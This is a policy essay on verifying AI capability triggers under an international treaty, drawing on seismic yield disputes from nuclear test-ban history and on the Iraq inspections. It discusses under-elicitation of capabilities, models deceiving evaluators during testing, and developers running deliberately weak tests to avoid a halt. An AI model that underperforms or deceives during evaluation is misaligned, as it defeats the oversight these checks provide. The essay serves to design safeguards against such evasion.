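States could avoid arguing over each finding by limiting training compute directly, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does with its cap of 10²⁴ operations. Negotiators would still need to include a margin of sorts for later enhancements when setting the cap. If those enhancements have a compute-equivalent gain of 5, a model trained at the cap could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. States would still argue about hidden capability, but a treaty between rivals would benefit considerably from having those arguments mostly during negotiations and scheduled reviews, when no particular developer's model is being judged.

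But the cap would stop harmless large models and permit any dangerous small ones. A capability trigger is meant to avoid both errors, and could do so reliably if elicitation were good enough.

States could combine a compute cap with capability findings. The cap would set the outer limit on training, and the findings would determine whether a model below the cap needs extra restrictions or whether states should lower the cap. The cap would also limit how far a developer could scale up training after a mistaken finding of "not met". Because such a mistake would do less harm, the capability test would need a smaller margin.

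## How nuclear test limits dealt with a biased measurement

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over a correction much like an elicitation margin. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of about 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb). Each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

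The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what instruments could measure. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) recounts that negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left a blank for the limit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon opened with 100. His secretary of state then raised the offer because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these three limits. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

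### From a seismic wave to a yield

Analysts started with the P wave, which travels through the body of the Earth by compressing rock, much as sound compresses air. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the formula for its magnitude, m:

m = log₁₀(A / T) + D

A is the largest height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and D corrects for the distance to the explosion. Analysts averaged the magnitudes from many stations.

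They then converted the magnitude into a yield, Y, using past explosions whose yields they knew. The US government kept its exact constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

After 1976 the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose to about 6.2. An explosion of that magnitude in Nevada would yield about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

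But the Soviet waves had passed through different rock. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the wave strongly. An explosion there therefore looked larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. The United States had already seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

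The solution was to subtract a bias correction, b, from the Soviet magnitude before converting it:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25(m − b) − 4.95

The table applies this formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2.

| Bias correction | Who supported it | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | US practice before 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government from 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Middle of the range given by the Office of Technology Assessment | 230 kilotons |
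| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Raising the correction from 0.2 to 0.45 halves the estimated yield. Even with the largest correction, the estimate for this test is slightly over the limit. Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock probably explained the excess. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991), the seismologist Lynn Sykes later fitted a formula to part of the Soviet site itself. That formula gives about 152 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2.

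Random error came on top of the bias. US officials usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that a 150-kiloton test had a 95% chance of reading between 75 and 300. Analysts could reduce this error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

F = e^(ln K / √z)

Averaging estimates from three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, but it does not fix a wrong bias correction.

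### How seismologists estimated the bias

Seismologists needed a measurement without the P wave's bias. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet tests, uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as Rayleigh waves did. A correction of 0.2 was too small to make the estimates agree. About 0.35 worked for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

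Evernden and Marsh also describe a check against non-seismic evidence, a US intelligence estimate that the warheads on several new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union appeared to have done little testing in that range before 1976 but to have carried out five tests at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35 to 0.4, those five tests had estimated yields of 300 to 500 kilotons. The argument assumes that the Soviet Union tested these warheads at full yield.

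### Accusations of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested.

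Van der Vink and Paine attribute the small correction to caution, since it made the United States unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh say that the government never gave its reasons. If caution was the reason, the panel had in effect built an unlabelled guard band into the measurement. From 1981 to 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on these inflated yield estimates. An elicitation margin built into a capability finding could mislead later readers in the same way.

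Some critics thought even the small correction was a concession. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of about 300 kilotons look lawful. The Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection* reports that people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons. But in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

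The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect. They reasoned that if the Soviet Union had at first been testing right up to 150 kilotons, the later tests must have exceeded that limit. But Sykes's recalculated yields show no test above 120 kilotons in the main testing area there between July 1973 and June 1979, so the yields could grow without breaking the treaty.

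US officials also treated the uncertainty as a sign of cheating. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or lower, and the same chance of measuring above 600. Repeated cheating would have been even harder to hide. If the bias value were correct and the errors independent, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or less about one time in five, and five such tests would all do so about four times in 10,000.

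In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating" the treaty. But a large measurement error makes a violation harder to rule out without making it more likely to have happened.

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern of tests and concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance. With a bias correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, as did about the same number of US tests measured by the same method. Such results are expected because about half of all tests at exactly the limit will appear to exceed it.

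Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article does not independently support it. Stronger support comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed US nuclear weapons and had little reason to excuse Soviet tests. One of its officials told the Senate in 1987 that the yields were consistent with the limit.

### Slight breaches

A nuclear device does not always explode with the yield its designers predict. The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised this problem in the spring of 1974, when the Soviet Union raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes", according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They agreed to allow for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in what became known as the "whoops" clause.

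The clause covered only the tester's error in predicting a yield, so it could excuse a test that actually reached 155 kilotons by accident. If the other side measured 170 kilotons, the clause could not settle whether the test had breached the limit or the rock had distorted the measurement.

A capability treaty has a similar need, because a developer can't predict exactly when a model in training will reach the trigger. If the model turns out to have passed it already, the developer should have to stop, but passing the trigger should not by itself count as a violation.

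### Calibrating the test sites

The parties had foreseen the bias problem. The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The other side could then match a known yield to the signal it had recorded. But the exchange depended on ratification, which some US senators opposed because they doubted the measurements. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

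The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. US officials said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods could match this once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

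CORRTEX estimates also depended on which measurements the analyst used. For a 62-kiloton US test in granite, measurements from a broad time window gave an average of 110 kilotons, while those from a narrower window gave 60. A one-metre error in the cable's distance from a 150-kiloton explosion would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own site while scientists from the other measured it. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the test at $25 million and reported that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring. The governments kept the official results secret, so the on-site figures below come from press reports.

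| Explosion | Measured on site | Estimated from seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | 155 to 163 kilotons | 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | 115 kilotons (US team) and 122 kilotons (Soviet team) | 113 kilotons |

The last figure comes from Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989). They used curves drawn from earlier explosions, so the close match supports the larger bias correction. But their estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.62, and one close match could be partly luck.

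The Nevada result was awkward for the United States because its preferred method appeared to show an American violation. The State Department said the test had complied, which was quite possible given CORRTEX's margin of error. American officials had been much less willing to allow for measurement error when judging Soviet tests.

New protocols followed in June 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they provided for seismic monitoring and on-site measurement for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to FAS. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

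Better measurement can't resolve a dispute if one side benefits from keeping it open. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately prolonged this one. They favoured such a ban themselves, but they quote a former Pentagon official who had opposed it. He wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on a method useless for policing a complete ban would help delay one.

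Calibration left some doubt, even among people who wanted the question settled. Sykes estimated five Soviet tests from 1976 to mid-1988 at 157 to 170 kilotons. He judged them all consistent with compliance but could not rule out breaches of 10% or less. He also found that the bias varied within the test site. His formula for the south-western part would have put a 150-kiloton explosion in the north-east at about 98 kilotons.

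### How far the comparison holds

An eight-hour trigger resembles the 150-kiloton limit because the verdict can depend on a correction whose size the parties dispute. But seismic bias made Soviet explosions look too large, so too small a correction led to false accusations. Elicitation gaps make AI systems look less capable than they are, so too small a margin leads to missed triggers. The cautious choice was therefore a small correction for yields, but it would be a large one for capability. Either choice puts more results above the threshold, which the party under test is likely to see as unfair.

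The yield of a nuclear test also doesn't change after the explosion, although the two countries may have defined yield slightly differently. Calibrating the Semipalatinsk test site could therefore improve estimates of tests carried out years before. A model's capabilities aren't fixed in this way, so better methods next year may reveal more about the model without showing what ten engineers could have achieved with it in 60 days this year.

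The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next, so a few explosions of known yield could calibrate the yield estimates for all the others in the same area. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model with a planted capability, because the testers' supervisors know the right answer in advance. But each new model, and probably each new kind of task, needs its own calibration, as different parts of the Semipalatinsk test site did.

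The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a cheat can't rely on random error, because it may make a violation look worse. A cheat can exploit systematic error if it is large, works to the cheat's advantage and goes unrecognised by the other side. The Soviet Union couldn't change the rock deep under its test site, but a developer can widen an elicitation gap by hardening a model or withholding advice on scaffolds. The developer may also know the size of the gap much better than the testers do. Calibration data from a submitting party would therefore need independent checks even more than the Soviet yields did.

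States could still avoid some of the delay by starting calibration at signature rather than ratification. They could also put the correction in a technical annex that experts can revise. The United States increased its bias correction several times without renegotiating the 150-kiloton limit, but it acted alone and kept the constants secret. An authorised body should publish its method and apply it to every party's models, including those of the states that argued for a large margin.

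## Who must show that elicitation was thorough

Even when the test method is published, people can still dispute whether the testers applied it properly. In the imagined treaty, the testers report that the model completed 33 of the 50 tasks and hand over a long record of what they tried. Other states may suspect that the work was half-hearted, so the treaty has to settle who bears the burden of proof.

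### Three duties

Common-law courts distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the judge with it. The side that must persuade normally also loses if the judge stays undecided, but a treaty can assign that risk separately.

- Whoever must produce the evidence runs the tests, keeps the logs and hands them over. A developer can have this duty without having to convince anybody, just as a company keeps accounts for its auditor.
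- Whoever must persuade has to convince the authorised body that the elicitation was thorough, or that it wasn't.
- Whoever bears the doubt loses out if the body can't decide. If training continues, the other states live with the risk of a missed trigger. If it stops, the submitting party pays for a halt that may be unnecessary.

A rule agreed in advance, such as stopping training when the chance that the model has the capability exceeds one third, settles many doubtful cases. But the body can apply the rule only if the record supports a reasonable estimate, so it needs a default for cases where the record does not, such as when half the logs are missing.

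### The submitting party shows it

The developer is the obvious party to produce evidence that elicitation was thorough. It has the weights, the earlier versions and the training software, and its staff know which prompts and scaffolds suit the model. It already tests its models, so the extra work is fairly small.

The developer has little incentive to elicit a model's full hacking ability, because a low score lets it continue training. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, by assigning its best engineers to the next product and leaving the hacking test to a small team with an old scaffold.

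The EU's code of practice makes developers responsible for most of this work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. They must also bring in independent external evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts a developer from this second requirement if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The exemption for failing to appoint an evaluator would work badly in a treaty, because a party that wanted to avoid a halt would have little reason to look hard for one.

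Following the code is optional, but developers must comply with the law behind it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, seek access to models and recall them. A developer therefore judges its own model first, and officials can then challenge that judgement.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers be required to justify their evaluation assumptions or stop. This rule would give the developer all three duties. Outside experts would have to agree that the assumptions held "with very high probability". A developer would have to stop whether it supplied a bad list of assumptions or no list, so it could not gain by staying silent.

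A review by METR (2026) shows how a developer can produce plenty of evidence and still fail to persuade. Anthropic argued in a February report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR, which also saw some non-public material, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not show that the risk was high, but under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a regulator who agreed with METR could have stopped development.

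Whoever has the duty to persuade also needs a definite claim to defend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The ten-engineer clause provides such a claim for hacking, because it states who is using the model, with what budget and by what date.

### When Iraq had to prove absence

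The inspections in Iraq show how badly a duty to prove absence can go. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and to give them up under international supervision. The Council would lift its ban on Iraqi exports only once it agreed that Iraq had complied. Iraq therefore had to produce the evidence and persuade the Council, and any remaining doubt counted against it.

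Iraq's early declarations were false. It hid part of its stocks, then secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991 without keeping full records. It also denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. When it later claimed to have nothing left, it could not document the destruction, and its earlier lies gave inspectors good reason to doubt it.

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and demanded a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". Iraq supplied about 12,000 pages. On 27 January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council about an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. That left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq also had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax.

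Blix and the US government drew very different conclusions from these gaps. Blix warned the Council in February not to assume the missing agent existed, though he couldn't rule it out. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, had already told the Council that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent. His government read the gaps alongside intelligence reports that later proved wrong, and a US-led coalition invaded in March.

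The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions, and the unexplained gaps had mostly been in the paperwork.

A gap in the record can be evidence of concealment, though often weak evidence. Suppose the body thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability. If parties with something to hide leave gaps 90% of the time, and other parties do so 60% of the time, a gap raises the chance to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. That increase justifies another test but comes nowhere near proving that the model has the capability.

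A capability treaty has an important advantage over the inspections in Iraq, because testers can run a saved model again, whereas nobody could repeat the destruction of 1991 with witnesses present. The treaty should therefore require developers to preserve the tested version, its earlier versions and the logs from the start of training. A developer that loses the logs should have to pause and submit to a new test, but the body should not treat the loss as proof that the model meets the trigger. Deleting the model would deserve a harsher response, because no new test could then replace the missing evidence.

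### The international evaluator does its own elicitation

An international evaluator that does its own testing doesn't have to trust the submitting party's effort, and it can use the same methods on every country's models. National institutes already do some of this work. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said in December that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment.

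However, testing before deployment may be too late to halt training. Bello points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The evaluator needs a right to enter while the developer is still training the model and using it internally.

#### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic is some of the best evidence of what such access can achieve. METR examined whether Anthropic's AI research was speeding up and how much of the change was due to AI, though it did not test a dangerous capability.

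Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, about a third of what the ten engineers in the treaty clause would put in. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but paid it nothing.

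METR had unusually broad access to data. Its list of that data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from training, the computing used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. An evaluator on those terms could check a developer's records of elicitation but could not try a better scaffold on the models.

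METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Access also let METR correct the public account. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk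 Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that view from the published report alone.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

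These terms were better than some earlier ones. Anthropic could veto the whole text of a smaller review published in October, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full report without redactions, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged on the company's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, accepting that some material should not be made public but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

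A treaty body would face the same conflict with much more at stake. If it finds "not met" and cannot show a rival state why, that state has to take the body's word for it. Developers may reasonably keep commercial secrets out of published findings, but they should have no right to withhold them from the body or from the cleared foreign experts who review its work.

#### Independence, security and follow-up

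An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to accommodate them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of a pilot exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and would bar them from holding shares in the companies they assess. A treaty evaluator also needs a legal right of access, so that it can press a company without losing its next assignment.

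Deep access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator holding several developers' weights would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. It would be safer for the evaluator to work on the developer's premises, using its own tasks and software on machines the developer can't secretly monitor or alter.

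Access doesn't guarantee good evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that major companies have promised to give evaluators access. Even useful results may not lead to action. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so the true rate of inaction could be lower. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, but only one case led to binding action. In principle, a treaty that attached a fixed consequence to each finding would ensure that findings led to action.

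### A challenging state shows that a better method exists

Under a challenge rule, a finding of "not met" stands until another state proves it wrong. The rule has the advantage of requiring positive evidence. A challenger who gets the model past 80% within the clause's limits has proved the finding wrong, provided the body can reproduce the result. Inspectors in Iraq also found positive evidence easier to act on. In February 2003 they established that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly more than 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles within weeks.

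A rival's motive to exaggerate matters less if the body ignores bare claims and reruns every demonstration. It is more worrying that the states most able to find a large elicitation gap may be the least willing to report it. An intelligence agency with an excellent hacking scaffold may not want to reveal it, and giving the method to the body could also show the competing developer how to get more from its own model.

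Access is an even bigger obstacle. Outsiders can challenge a finding about a public model as far as its API allows, but they can't run a model that exists only on the developer's servers. They may also lack the computing power. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Even if that is a large exaggeration, a rule that relies on challengers leaves the rest of the world with unresolved doubts about the most important models.

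### The duty shifts once the record meets a standard

A treaty can combine these approaches. The submitting party would first have to produce a record that meets a fixed standard, which would require the minimum budget, several scaffolds and a good recovery rate on planted capabilities. The authorised body would then check the record and repeat part of the work. If the record passed, anyone who still doubted the result would have to identify a specific fault or show that a better method exists.

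METR's 2024 guidelines provide much of the procedure for showing that elicitation was thorough. Testers attest that they know of no easy way to improve the score and that any safety margin is large enough to cover later gains. A second team then tries to beat the result, and testers check the margin by comparing the model's later performance with the forecast.

The attestation makes named people responsible for the claim, but it could also reward testers who hardly looked for improvements, since they can truthfully say that they know of none. The second team is a better safeguard because it tests the result rather than the testers' sincerity. It should have its own scaffold, full access to the model and no stake in the outcome. It should receive the first team's record only after a few days of independent work, so that it doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

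The amount of checking needed depends on what a party could gain from a weak test. Let G be the gain if a weak test goes undetected, L the penalty if it doesn't, and q the chance of detection. A weak test doesn't pay if:

L > G × (1 − q) / q

Suppose the body sends a second team to check one finding in four, and the team exposes a weak test 80% of the time. Then q, the chance that a weak test is exposed, is 0.2, and the penalty has to exceed four times the gain. If a weak test would give the party six months of extra training, the penalty has to be equivalent to more than two years of training. If the body checks every finding, q rises to 0.8 and a penalty equivalent to six or seven weeks is enough. Random checks may be enough for models far below the trigger, but a second team should check every model near it.

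If a challenge succeeds, the submitting party should again have to show that its elicitation was thorough. A challenger might reproduce a higher score on the model itself, or show that a method missing from the record raised a comparable model's score by ten points. The submitting party would then have 30 days to test the method under the body's supervision, or training would pause.

The standard has to be demanding because mistakes become much harder to correct once the duty shifts. A party might complete every item on the list with little effort. That is a reason to judge the record mainly by results, such as the share of planted capabilities that testers recovered, and to revise the standard each year.

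### One dispute under four rules

Suppose a state tests its developer's unreleased model with 2.5 million tokens per task and reports a time horizon of two hours. A rival argues that the horizon is 14 hours with 50 million tokens, because AISI found that ratio in other frontier models. The trigger is eight hours. The ten-engineer clause easily covers the larger budget. The rival can't run the model, and its claim may be wrong. The table follows the dispute in two cases, one where the model reaches 14 hours and one where it reaches only five.

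| Who must show thoroughness | What happens first | If the model reaches 14 hours | If the model reaches five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting party | The body rejects the small test, and training pauses until the party runs a larger one | "Met", if the party tests honestly | "Not met", once the party persuades the body |
| International evaluator | The evaluator runs the larger test | "Met" | "Not met" |
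| Challenging state | The two-hour result stands, because the rival cannot run the model | "Not met", which is a missed trigger | "Not met" |
| Submitting party until its record meets the standard, then challengers | The party repeats the test at the larger budget, and the body checks it | "Met" | "Not met", unless a challenger shows a better method |

The rival's argument from other models justifies a larger test but not a finding of "met". The larger test would cost only about $15,000, so there is no good reason to leave the dispute unresolved. Only the challenge rule leaves it unresolved, and it misses the trigger as a result.

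The dispute is harder if both sides accept the larger budget. Suppose the submitting party reports five hours from a thorough test, and the rival says its secret scaffold would reach 14 hours. If the submitting party had the full duty to persuade, it would have to disprove a claim about a method it has never seen, and which the evaluator might not have either. Under the shifting rule, the rival would have to lend the scaffold to the body, which could run it in a secure room without showing it to the developer. If the rival refused, the claim should lapse, since otherwise any state could force a halt by claiming to have a secret scaffold.

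The doubt rule still matters after thorough testing. Suppose the remaining correction factor has a median of 1.1 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the measured horizon is five hours, there is about a 3% chance that the true horizon is eight hours or more, and training can continue. If the measured horizon is seven hours, the chance is about 42%. A rule that stops training when this chance exceeds one third would halt it even if the rival said nothing.

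### States that cannot afford large tests

A full test under the clause would be expensive for a small government. The $10,000 allowance for each of fifty tasks comes to $500,000, and at $100 an hour the ten engineers would cost more than $300,000. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the party that wants to train should pay, through a common fund, in proportion to the computing it uses for training. The body should choose the testers, because a developer that hired its own evaluator could favour one that tends to report low scores.

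Poorer states also need a way to challenge findings. They could submit a lead, such as a published scaffold that the record doesn't mention, without running the test themselves. The body would try it on a few tasks and pay for a full test if the score rose. Each state might get a few funded leads a year, which would limit frivolous ones. Poorer states could also send staff to work on the evaluator's teams, so somebody they trust has seen the evidence.

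Small developers should not have to pay for a full test of a model obviously far below the trigger. The short test that Jorgensen and colleagues used to tell generations of models apart would cost about $24 at AISI's highest price per token. A model that did much worse on this test than an older, fully tested one could receive a provisional finding of "not met". The body would still need to check for specialised training, because a generally weak model could be strong at hacking.

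### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

Developers can fairly object that no test can prove a model lacks a capability, because someone can always imagine another scaffold. If the treaty demands certainty, the submitting party can never meet its duty, and the trigger becomes a permanent ban on training. Iraq was in a similar position by 2003, when any evidence it could still offer was unlikely to satisfy its accusers.

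The objection is much weaker against a limited claim. Nobody can prove that "no one will ever make this model hack a network", but evidence can make it more or less likely that "ten engineers could not bring it to 80% in 60 days with $10,000 per task". A second team can try to refute the limited claim, and planted capabilities can show how often the testers miss something. The submitting party should have to complete the work that the standard lists and pass both checks. It should not have to rule out methods nobody has thought of, because the margin, the expiry date and the right to reopen a finding address that risk.

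This reply is weaker for a model that might act on its own. If Barnett and Thiergart are right about how hard autonomous capabilities are to elicit, no standard for the elicitation record would be both achievable and adequate. An adequate standard would then amount to a halt, and states that want a halt should negotiate it openly instead of hiding it in a rule about evidence.
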